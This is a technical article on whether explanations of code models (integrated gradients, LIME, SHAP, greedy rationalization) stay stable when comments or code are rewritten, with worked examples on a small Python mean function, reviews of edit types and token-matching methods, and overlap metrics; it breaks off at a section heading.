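# Stability of code-model explanations when comments or code are rewritten

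## Explanations of code models and what it means to rewrite an input

A code model is a neural network that takes source code, with or without comments, and outputs a label, text or more code. Programmers use such models to find bugs, summarise functions and complete unfinished ones. The output doesn't show how the network produced it, so researchers have built explainers, methods that link the output to particular parts of the input. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when someone rewrites the input, for instance by renaming a variable or rewording a comment.

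Take a three-line Python function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    # return the average of the list
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

It fails on an empty list, because `len(xs)` is then zero and Python cannot divide by zero. Suppose that a classifier estimates the probability that a function lacks a check for this case, and that it outputs 0.9 here. (The classifier and its numbers are imaginary.)

A tokenizer first splits the function into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. If each word and symbol counts as one token, the example has 23 tokens, seven of them in the comment. *CodeBERT* (2020) introduced a widely used model with 125 million parameters. Its input follows the usual arrangement, a single sequence made up of an opening marker, the natural-language words, a separator, the code tokens and an end marker. A classifier built on the model uses the vector that the network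 computes for the opening marker. That vector can depend on every token in the sequence, so the word "average" in the comment can affect the label just as the division sign can.

Real tokenizers split text by how often character strings occur, so token boundaries need not match the grammar of the programming language. Renaming `xs` may therefore also change the number of tokens. In *TokDrift* (2025), edits as small as changing whitespace or renaming an identifier substantially changed the outputs of nine code models.

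Explanations of the classifier's output come in two common forms. An attribution scores each token's contribution to the output, perhaps 0.5 for `/`, 0.3 for `len` and 0 for the rest. A rationale is a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the same output, here perhaps `/` and `len`. Some explainers score larger units. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) group tokens into meaningful pieces, such as a single requirement in a prompt. They argue that developers do not think one token at a time.

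To follow the arithmetic of the explainers, suppose that only two tokens matter to the classifier, and that deleting them has these effects:

| Tokens kept | Probability of a missing check |
|---|---|
| neither `/` nor `len` | 0.1 |
| `/` only | 0.3 |
| `len` only | 0.1 |
| both | 0.9 |

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input number changed slightly. It can mislead when taken at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input caused the whole rise. The same can happen when a classifier is already confident.

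Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ indexes one input number. A text or code model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the token's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline with all embeddings set to zero. They argue that this works well in practice, even though it corresponds to no valid text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. A sum replaces the integral, usually with 20 to 300 steps, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation model. The scores should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called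 completeness, so a user can check whether the steps were fine enough.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not each token's share. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input receives nothing and the second receives everything. The model and its output are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is a mistake, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

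### LIME

LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model as a black box and approximate it near one input with a simpler model:

1. Delete a random selection of words from the input, and repeat this many times.
2. Run the model on each reduced copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain, using at most $K$ words. Its coefficients are the attribution.

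In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $z$ is a reduced copy, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros recording which words it keeps, $D$ a distance, $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood and $\Omega$ the limit on the number of words.

Suppose that in the toy table each missing token halves a copy's weight. The fit then gives `/` a score of 0.6 and `len` a score of 0.4. It predicts 0.83 for the complete function, where the classifier outputs 0.9, because a straight-line model cannot reproduce an effect that depends on two tokens together. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues also record only whether a word is present, not where. The word "return" occurs in the comment and again as a Python keyword, so this version of LIME deletes both at once and gives them one score.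 Separating the comment's effect from the code's requires masking tokens by position.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. With tokens as players, one adds them to an empty input one at a time, notes how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

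$N$ is the set of all $M$ tokens, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. In the toy table, `/` adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 0.5. `len` adds 0 or 0.6, so it receives 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the full rise in output from 0.1 to 0.9.

The formula requires an output for every subset, and 23 tokens have about 8.4 million subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that a regression like LIME's recovers the Shapley values if a subset of size $|S|$ has the weight $(M-1)/\big[\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)\big]$. This weight is greatest for nearly empty and nearly full inputs. Their KernelSHAP method runs this regression on a sample of subsets.

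They also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three desirable properties, one of which is that the scores sum correctly. The result does not specify what "absent" means. One could delete `/`, cover it with a mask token or replace it with another operator, and each option may give a different $v$. Sarpong and Commey regard this choice as often the most consequential in this family of methods.

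### Greedy rationalization

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of tokens from which a language model would still predict the same next token. The same procedure works for a label. Finding the best set is intractable, so they build one up step by step. The search starts with an empty set $S^{(0)}$ and at each step adds the token that most raises the probability of the original output $y$:

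$$S^{(n+1)}=S^{(n)}\cup\Big\{\arg\max_{k\notin S^{(n)}}\,p\big(y\mid x_{S^{(n)}\cup\{k\}}\big)\Big\}$$

The search stops once $y$ is again the model's most probable output. On the toy classifier, it adds `/` first because that raises the probability to 0.3. This is below one half, so the search continues, adds `len`, reaches 0.9 and stops. If `/` alone had left the probability at 0.1, all 23 tokens would have tied in the first round, and the search could have started with a useless one.

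The procedure relies on the model making sensible predictions from fragments, which may not have appeared in its training data. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-2, given only the word "the" at a later position in a text, predicted another "the". They therefore fine-tuned the model on texts with randomly dropped words, which stopped the repetition without hurting performance on complete texts. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) does the same before applying the method to code. The drawback is that the rationale then describes the fine-tuned model, whose weights differ from the original's.

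### Cost and randomness

| Explainer | Access needed | Model runs for the 23-token example | Random from run to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20–300, each with a gradient | no |
| LIME | outputs only | 5,000 in a typical setting | yes |
| KernelSHAP | outputs only | about 2,100 | yes |
| Greedy rationalization | output probabilities | 45 for a two-token rationale | no |

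Khati and colleagues give the number of model runs for KernelSHAP as twice the number of tokens plus 2,048, which is 3,048 for an input of 500 tokens. They chose greedy rationalization partly because it takes less computation, but whether it does depends on the length of the rationale. On the same input, a rationale of seven tokens already takes more runs than KernelSHAP, although each run is on a much shorter input.

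Randomness matters more for stability. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) names instability as the most frequent criticism of the method, because a feature can count in favour of an output in one run and against it in the next unless the user fixes the random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this by explaining the same inputs repeatedly with different seeds. The disagreement between those runs is the noise floor, and an explanation must change by more than that after an edit before the change is evidence that the edit had an effect. On tabular data and with unequal computing budgets, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

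### Faithful, plausible and stable

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Highlighting `/` and `len` looks right to a programmer because the bug is there. But if most training functions with "average" in a comment happened to lack the check, the classifier might have learned the word instead of the division. A faithful explanation would then highlight "average", and the programmer might dismiss it as nonsense. Something similar may explain why the tokens that integrated gradients picks out in code often do not match human intuition, as *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) notes. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the model relies on unexpected tokens or the explainer misidentifies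 the tokens it relies on.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail in some cases. No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies whose results can differ between tasks and models.

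Stability is one such proxy. In this setting it means the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input is rewritten, after matching old tokens to new ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, expressed the general idea as a ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, and searched for the nearby input that makes it largest:

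$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\tilde x\ \text{near}\ x}\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert}$$

In one test, a slight change to a photograph moved the probability of the predicted class only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the explanation remarkably different.

Researchers disagree about whether such a result discredits the explainer. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption that if two inputs and their outputs are similar, the model's reasoning must be similar too, so an explainer that gives different explanations is unfaithful. *ExSum* (2022) gives the counterexample of a decision tree whose first split tests whether one feature exceeds a threshold. Inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 follow different branches, where the output may depend on entirely different features, so a correct explainer should give different explanations. This seems to rule out stability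 as a definition of faithfulness. An explainer that always highlighted the first token would also be perfectly stable but worthless. Instability can still serve as a warning sign, provided that someone then finds its cause.

### Altered copies for testing and for training

Data augmentation means making altered copies of examples, and the term covers two procedures. In the first, a tester takes a trained classifier, renames `xs` to `values` in an example, and explains the output for both versions without changing the classifier's weights. In the second, a developer adds the renamed copy to the training data and trains again, which produces a second classifier with new weights. If the explanation of the original function then differs between the two classifiers, this may be because the second one learned to rely on different tokens. The fine-tuning step in greedy rationalization belongs to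 the second procedure, even though its purpose is to explain.

Now suppose the tester keeps the same classifier and changes the comment to "compute the mean of the values". The probability stays at 0.9, but the highest score moves from `/` to "mean". The unchanged probability does not show whether the model's reasoning changed or only the explanation of it, because a model can reach the same label from different evidence.

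Patel's main experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two, even with a frozen model. Patel trained a classifier to predict income from census records, fixed its weights, and then replaced each person's age with a coarse value for their age group. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the people tested. Depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% kept their class but had KernelSHAP's score for age change by more than it normally would between reruns. With LIME, the change exceeded normal rerun variation in only two of six groupings. The order of the features by importance hardly changed with either explainer, so a study that compared only rankings would have found almost no change.

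The KernelSHAP shift was therefore more than sampling noise, but Patel does not call it an error of the explainer. The ages had changed in both the frozen model's inputs and the background data that KernelSHAP uses for absent features, and the design cannot separate the effects of these changes from a fault in the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem in 2017, when they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish artefacts of altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

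## What each kind of rewriting changes in comments and in code

Some of this uncertainty comes from the edit itself. If an edit meant to preserve a program's meaning changes it, a different explanation may be correct. A tester therefore needs to know what each kind of edit does before comparing explanations.

Researchers rewrite ordinary text by replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping words, or by translating a sentence into another language and back. Software engineers rewrite code by renaming variables, adding code that has no effect, or restructuring loops and branches. The text edits suit comments because people can usually follow a sentence with a word missing or out of place, whereas one misplaced token in code can stop the program from running.

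### Replacing, inserting, deleting and swapping tokens

The word-level edits might change the comment and the last line of `mean` as follows:

| Edit | Comment | Code | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | return the mean of the list | `return sum(xs) // len(xs)` | rounds the result down |
| Random insertion | return the average mean of the list | `return sum(xs) mean / len(xs)` | does not parse |
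| Random deletion | return average of the list | `return sum(xs) len(xs)` | does not parse |
| Random swap | return the list of the average | `return len(xs) / sum(xs)` | divides the wrong way round |

Replacing "average" with "mean" in a comment leaves the description accurate, but a thesaurus ignores context and could equally offer "ordinary". A near-synonym such as "median" can do more harm because it is harder to notice. If the function computes an average, "return the median of the list" reads well but is false. Code has few true synonyms. When Dong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation*, applied synonym replacement to a Python program, the variable `j` became "watt second", presumably because J is the symbol for the joule. The effect of an edit to code also depends on the kind of token changed. To test a tool that repairs compilation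 errors, *OrdinalFix* (2023) generated faulty programs on the principle that edits to punctuation and keywords mostly cause syntax errors, while replaced identifiers tend to cause errors of meaning.

Random insertion usually adds a synonym of a word already in the text, which makes a comment clumsy but leaves it readable. In the code of `mean`, inserting an ordinary word anywhere causes a syntax error. A minus sign inserted after `return` is valid syntax but gives every result the wrong sign.

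Deleting any of the six words in the comment leaves the program unchanged, although without "average" a reader can no longer tell what the function returns. Deleting the `#` makes Python treat the words as code. The function needs ten of its 16 code tokens to parse. Deleting any one of the other six (`return`, `sum`, `len` and the three uses of `xs`) leaves a function that parses but no longer computes a mean. Five of these deletions cause an error when the function runs on an ordinary list, while deleting `return` makes it return `None` without an error. LIME and KernelSHAP also delete tokens, so many of the copies they feed to a code model are not valid programs.

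The rules also differ between languages. Go treats an unused variable or import as a compilation error, so deleting the only line that uses one stops the program from compiling. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) avoids this by collecting the affected names in a list, so the program still refers to them.

Swapping two words can leave a comment grammatical but meaningless. Swapping `sum` and `len` leaves the code valid, but the function returns 0.33 for `[2, 4]` instead of 3. Swapping two statements doesn't change the result if neither depends on the other, but Dong and colleagues chose statements at random. In their example, they swapped a loop header with a `print` statement that uses the loop's variable.

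Random edits also produce unusual mistakes. *Syntax and Stack Overflow* (2019) compared the errors caused by random token edits with those in Python code that people had posted on a programming forum. The two distributions differed for insertions, deletions and replacements. Randomly damaged code may therefore be unfamiliar even to a model trained on plenty of faulty human code, and this alone may change the model's explanation.

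### Back-translation

Translating the comment "return the average of the list" into French and back might produce "send back the mean of the list", which keeps the meaning but loses the technical sense of "return". Terms that also have an everyday meaning are most at risk. For example, a "string" of characters is a *chaîne* in French, which can be translated back as "chain".

Dong and colleagues also ran each line of code through an English–French translator, and "in range" came back as "at range" in one place and "in the range" in another, neither of which is valid Python.

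Translating code into another programming language and back keeps the syntax valid more often, but it can change behaviour. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) explains that one language may lack an equivalent for a construct or library function in another. For `mean`, a translation into Java has to specify a number type, which Python leaves open. With integers, Java's division drops the fraction, so the mean of `[2, 3]` becomes 2. With floating-point numbers, Java returns the special value NaN ("not a number") for an empty array instead of stopping with an error. Preserving that NaN result in the translation back to Python would remove the bug the classifier is meant to detect, while copying only the division sign would restore it.

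In research on code, "back-translation" often means something other than this round trip. In *Exploring Data Augmentation for Code Generation Tasks*, Chen and Lampouras (2023) used it to produce training pairs rather than reworded copies of a program. To train a model that translates C# into Java, they first trained one for the opposite direction, used it to turn 377,000 lines of Java into C#, and trained on the resulting pairs. With CodeBERT as the base model, this raised the share of exactly correct translations from 57.4% to 61.4%. They suspected that the synthetic code was of lower quality. They measured their results by overlap with reference answers, but named compilation and unit tests as the better check.

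Zhuo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Code Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, use "back-translation" to mean translating code between programming languages through a natural-language description. This is risky for a stability test because the description leaves out detail. A model asked to write code for "return the average of the list" might well add a check for an empty list that the original code lacked.

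### Renaming, dead code and restructuring

Renaming `xs` to `values` in all three places gives a function that behaves the same:

```python
def mean(values):
    # return the average of the list
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

If the comment had mentioned `xs`, it would now refer to a variable that no longer exists. The new name must also not already be in use. Renaming `xs` to `len` produces `len(len)`, which fails because a list is not a function. Code elsewhere may also depend on the old name. For example, the call `mean(xs=[1, 2])` stops working after the edit.

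A tester also has to choose what the new name suggests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses three options: a name proposed by CodeBERT, the placeholder `VAR_0`, and a random mix of letters and digits. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) drew names at random from 50 Python projects, favouring common names, so that each looked normal but rarely suited its context. A model could react differently to a placeholder, which removes a clue, than to an unsuitable name, which may add a false one.

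Renaming should also be limited to names that the program itself defines. Dong and colleagues illustrate a successful attack on a code model by changing the Java call `replaceFirst` to `substituteInitial`. Java's strings have no such method, so the altered program would not compile, and the model's wrong answer is weak evidence of fragility.

Dead code is code that never runs or has no effect:

```python
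def mean(xs):
    # return the average of the list
    if False:
        print(xs)
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Adding a dead branch leaves the function's behaviour the same, but it adds seven tokens and moves `/` from position 19 to 26. The added code can still be relevant to the model's task. If the dead branch contained `if len(xs) == 0: return 0`, the function would still crash on an empty list but would appear to include the missing check. A classifier might lower its probability because of this, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the new tokens. The equivalent change to a comment is adding an irrelevant remark, such as a ticket number.

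Control-flow restructuring changes how a program reaches its result. A loop can replace the call to `sum`:

```python
def mean(xs):
    # return the average of the list
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(xs):
        total += xs[i]
        i += 1
    return total / len(xs)
```

The two versions agree on lists of whole numbers, but only the original works on a set, because a set has no numbered positions. The `continue` statement, which skips the rest of a loop's body, can also cause errors. If a tool turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop and puts `i += 1` at the end, `continue` skips the increment and the loop may never finish. Comments have no control flow, so the closest equivalent is a change of grammar, as in "the list's average is the return value".

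Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, compare such edits by their effect on the syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from code. Renaming changes only the labels at the ends of its branches, while exchanging one kind of loop for another removes and adds many parts. The edits also differ in how far they move the remaining tokens, which matters when a tester later matches old tokens to new ones:

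| Edit to the code | Number of tokens | Tokens after the edit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | same | stay in place | changed behaviour |
| Random insertion | higher | move back | broken syntax |
| Random deletion | lower | move forward | broken syntax |
| Random swap | same | stay in place | broken syntax or changed behaviour |
| Back-translation | varies | usually move | changed behaviour |
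| Renaming | same | stay in place | name clashes |
| Dead code | higher | move back | side effects |
| Restructuring | varies | move or disappear | unusual inputs |

These entries assume one token per word or symbol, which real tokenizers do not guarantee.

### Checking an edit

Published tools that claim to preserve a program's meaning do not always do so. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 supposedly meaning-preserving transformations in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them, applied them to functions from a vulnerability dataset and inspected up to 20 results for each transformation. They rejected 23 of the 39 for changing what the code does. This does not show what share of the edited functions were wrong, but enough transformations failed that testers should not rely on a tool's description.

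Parsing is the quickest check. It catches the syntax error in `sum(xs) len(xs)` but not the rounding version with `//`. In languages such as Java, compilation also detects unknown names and mismatched types, but in Python it detects little beyond syntax errors.

A tester has to run the code to check its behaviour. The original program supplies the correct answers, so nobody needs to write them by hand. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method for translated code and notes that it gives assurance only about behaviour that the chosen inputs trigger. The faulty versions of `mean` show how much the choice of inputs matters. On the list `[1]`, both the swapped and the rounding versions return the right answer. The list `[2, 4]` exposes the swap but not the rounding, because 6 divided by 2 is a whole number. The list `[2, 3]` exposes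 both. The tests should also include the empty list, since the classifier's label depends on how the code handles it. Spiess and colleagues ran each rewritten program on its one original input and called this a sanity check.

Adding a print statement leaves the return value the same, but the program now writes extra output, which matters if another program reads it. Whether this changes the program's behaviour depends on what counts as behaviour. Hort and colleagues found added print statements among the supposedly harmless transformations in five publications.

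No parser or test can check the meaning of a comment, so someone has to read it. A tester can show readers the old comment, the new one and the code, and ask whether both comments describe the function correctly. Seeing the code helps readers notice when "median" has wrongly replaced "average". Automatic similarity scores may miss this error, since the two words occur in similar contexts. Zhuo and colleagues describe two tools that reduce the risk beforehand by replacing only words that are not keywords, one in comments and the other in search queries. Editing comments and code in separate copies also helps, as *SemRep* (2026) does with descriptions, syntax and formatting. If the explanation then changes, the tester knows which edit came before it.

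### Text edits as training data for code models

Dong and colleagues used text edits to enlarge the training data of code models, and did not require the results to be valid programs. About 15.5% of the augmented training examples had syntax errors. The team trained 4,560 models on tasks such as finding bugs, detecting duplicated code and identifying a program's author.

The effect depended strongly on the task. When CodeBERT had to recognise which of 250 exercises a Java program solved, its accuracy was 96.39% without augmentation and between 96.21% and 96.58% with the text edits. Authorship was another matter:

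| Training data for CodeBERT | Accuracy in identifying authors |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 90.98% |
| Random swap | 93.23% |
| Back-translation | 82.71% |
| Random deletion | 76.99% |
| Synonym replacement | 70.68% |
| Random insertion | 59.89% |

A likely reason is that the names a programmer chooses help identify who wrote the code. Replacing or adding words disturbs that evidence, while reordering statements leaves the names intact. The training set also had only 528 programs.

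Dong and colleagues conclude that augmentation need not respect syntax, because random swap often did better than conventional code edits. The support for this is limited, because with the full training data they found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from text edits over training without augmentation. Some of the edits may also have changed very little. In their example of random deletion, each word of a chosen statement had a 1% chance of being deleted, so a ten-word statement would stay intact about 90% of the time.

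Even if the conclusion holds for training, it does not apply to testing. A few faulty examples among thousands may not harm a model, but a stability test compares each edited copy with its own original, so a faulty copy invalidates that comparison. Dong and colleagues warn that their edits can change the correct label, especially in bug detection. Whether such training also changes a model's explanations is a separate question.

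### Checking the model's output

Even a harmless edit can change a model's output. The explanations from before and after the edit then account for different outputs, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Wang and Su (2018), in *Learning Blended, Precise Semantic Program Embeddings*, measured how often the output changed under rewrites that compilers routinely use. The models had to classify programs by what they do. They included code2vec, an old model that represents a program as a set of paths through its syntax tree, and LiGer, Wang and Su's own model, which also takes in records of the program running.

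| Rewrite | What it does | Changed predictions, code2vec | Changed predictions, LiGer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and variable propagation | replaces a variable with its known value | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Hoisting | moves a fixed calculation out of a loop | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Dead-code elimination | removes code that has no effect | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Loop unrolling | writes out a loop's steps one after another | 23.9% | 7.9% |

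Such rates depend on the task as well as the model. Rabin and colleagues used code2vec to predict the names of Java methods and calculated the prediction change percentage:

$$\mathrm{PCP}=100\cdot\frac{\text{number of edited copies with a different prediction}}{\text{number of edited copies}}$$

The share of predicted method names that changed ranged from 34% for adding an unused statement to 65% for swapping two statements. A method can have many possible names, so a small shift inside the model can more easily produce a different one. Initially wrong predictions also changed more often than correct ones.

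More recent models vary widely in how much rewriting affects them. Spiess and colleagues asked models to predict what short Python programs return. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.37% after renaming and to 95.79% after structural edits. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, started from the same figure and fell to about 76% after either kind of edit, so at least 23 in every 100 of its answers changed. The edits may not be the whole cause, because its accuracy on the unedited programs also fell to about 76% when the researchers added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. The near-perfect score may have depended on the benchmark's exact wording.

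Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual outputs. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write formal statements about how a circuit behaves. Renaming identifiers raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 percentage points, yet 19.5% of the outputs that had been correct became wrong. Adding only redundant parentheses made 27.0% of the originally correct outputs wrong. Testers therefore have to compare the outputs before and after rewriting for each input.

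For a classifier, the tester should record the probability as well as the label, and decide in advance how large a change in probability to accept. Suppose that renaming `xs` lowers the probability of a missing check from 0.9 to 0.6, while the output for an empty input stays at 0.1. The label is the same, but the Shapley values must now sum to 0.5 instead of 0.8, so at least one token's score has to fall. For a model that writes text or code, the tester should decide in advance whether two outputs must match word for word or only in meaning.

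Discarding every pair whose output changed leaves only the inputs on which the model is steadiest, so explanations may look more stable than they would across all inputs. Testers should therefore report how many pairs they discarded and examine the explanations for those pairs separately.

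## Comparing two explanations whose tokens differ

Suppose a tester renames `xs` to `values` and confirms that `mean` still behaves the same and that the classifier's output hasn't changed. The tester now wants to know how similar the two lists of scores are. The lists describe different tokens, so the tester first has to decide which old token corresponds to which new one.

### Matching old tokens to new ones

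Comparing scores by position works only if every token stays in place. Inserting the dead branch `if False: print(xs)` moves `/` from position 19 to a later position, and position 19 then holds the `xs` inside the call to `print`. Comparing by position would therefore match the score of `/` with the score of an argument in code that never runs.

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the SHAP scores of different film-review sentences that had the same sentiment label, but they describe no step for matching words. On a scale where 1 means identical, one model's average similarity was 0.11, and 0.09 after they replaced some words with synonyms. They treat low values as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but words in the same position in two sentences are usually unrelated,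 so the score could be near zero even if the model's reasoning were perfectly consistent.

A map avoids this by recording where each old token went:

| Edit to `mean` | Where the old tokens go | Tokens without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `xs` to `values` | all 23 keep their positions | none |
| Add the dead branch after the comment | 1–13 stay, 14–23 move back by seven | the seven new tokens |
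| Delete "average" from the comment | 1–9 stay, 11–23 move forward by one | old token 10 |

The safest way to build the map is to have the editing tool record it during the edit, as *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) does for single-word replacements. Matching tokens by spelling is less reliable because the same word can appear more than once. For example, `mean` contains `xs` three times, and "return" appears in both the comment and the code.

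The tokenizer may also split `values` into two pieces where `xs` was one token. Suppose `xs` scored 0.06 and each piece now scores 0.03. Adding the pieces gives 0.06, the same score as before. Averaging them, as Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) do in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, gives 0.03, as if the name had lost half its importance. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the pieces because SHAP scores are meant to sum to the change in output. Another option is to fix the units before running the explainer. The library in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) lets users define a word, phrase or sentence as one unit, so the explainer never removes half a name.

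For tokens with no counterpart, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, suggest separating the edited tokens from the rest and comparing each group on its own. For the dead branch, a tester could compare the 23 surviving tokens and then report what share of the total score went to the seven new ones. If that share were a third, comparing only the surviving tokens would miss the main change. They also point out that an edit can alter an explanation by changing the prediction or by changing the length and order of the input. A map helps the tester match tokens correctly, but it can't remove the model's response to a token's new position.

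When no record exists, for example because a language model rewrote the function, tools that compare syntax trees can propose a map, describing the difference between two versions as a series of updated, added, deleted and moved parts. In *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2021) ran three of these tools on 263,165 file revisions from ten Java projects. Where two tools disagreed about a statement, at least one had to be wrong, and they used similarity measures to decide which. Depending on the tool and the comparison, 20% to 36% of the revisions had inaccurate maps. The true share is probably higher, because this method missed between a quarter and a third of the errors that outside experts identified in a sample.

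In one example, a programmer replaced the type `HashMap` with `Map` and used `HashMap` again in a new line. The tool GumTree matched the old `HashMap` to the one in the new line instead of to `Map`, which had replaced it. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) found that GumTree is less accurate when it tries to match as many parts as possible, which is the default setting in version 3.0. A single test edit is usually simpler than a programmer's revision, so the error rate may be lower in stability tests.

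Fan and colleagues left out comments, which need a different method. In the back-translated comment "send back the mean of the list", two words correspond to the original "return". Other words may have no counterpart at all. In one set of sentence pairs used by Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, this was true of 63.8% of words, though those sentences differed more in content than a comment and its back-translation should. Their method looks for the cheapest set of links between the two sentences:

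$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the distance in meaning between old word $i$ and new word $j$, calculated from a language model's internal vectors. $P_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. The basic version must link every word, while two relaxed versions can leave some unlinked. A threshold then removes weak links.

The map therefore depends on a second model and a threshold, and a mistake in the map can look like a change in the explanation. If the word links are doubtful, the tester can match "return" with the phrase "send back", or treat the entire comment as one unit. Code translated into another programming language and back may have different variables and statements, so lines or blocks may be the smallest parts that still correspond.

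### Overlap of the top tokens

With a map in place, the simplest comparison is to check whether the same tokens come out on top. The Jaccard index divides the number of tokens that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the five highest-scoring tokens in `mean` are `sum`, `/`, `len`, `xs` and `return` before the renaming, and `sum`, `/`, `len`, `values` and `return` after it. Without a map, the sets share four of six different tokens, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. Matching `xs` to `values` raises it to 1, because the sets differ only in how that variable is spelled.

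Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two random sets of five tokens from an input of 25 share one token on average, and an overlap of one gives a Jaccard index of 1/9, or 0.11. The chance level is higher for short inputs. With ten tokens, two random sets of five have an average index of 0.35.

Published index values are hard to interpret on their own. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the essential tokens of ten prompts before and after adding one token at the end. The average index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for a Llama 3.1 model. Whether 0.45 is low depends on how long the prompts were and how many tokens counted as essential.

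The consistency index, also known as Kuncheva's index, corrects for chance. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives it as

$$I=\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

where $r$ is the number of shared tokens, $k$ the size of each set and $n$ the number of tokens in the input. For sets of five from 25 tokens, sharing one gives 0 and sharing four gives 0.75. The formula assumes that both inputs have the same length. After an insertion or deletion, a tester can instead shuffle the scores many times and see how much overlap the shuffled lists have.

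The choice of $k$ also affects measured agreement. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, warn that a small $k$ can leave out important tokens, while a large one brings in unimportant tokens and inflates agreement. If $k$ is large enough to include every token, the overlap is always perfect. They prefer to let $k$ vary with the input by counting only tokens that score above average and higher than both neighbours.

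### Order and size of the scores

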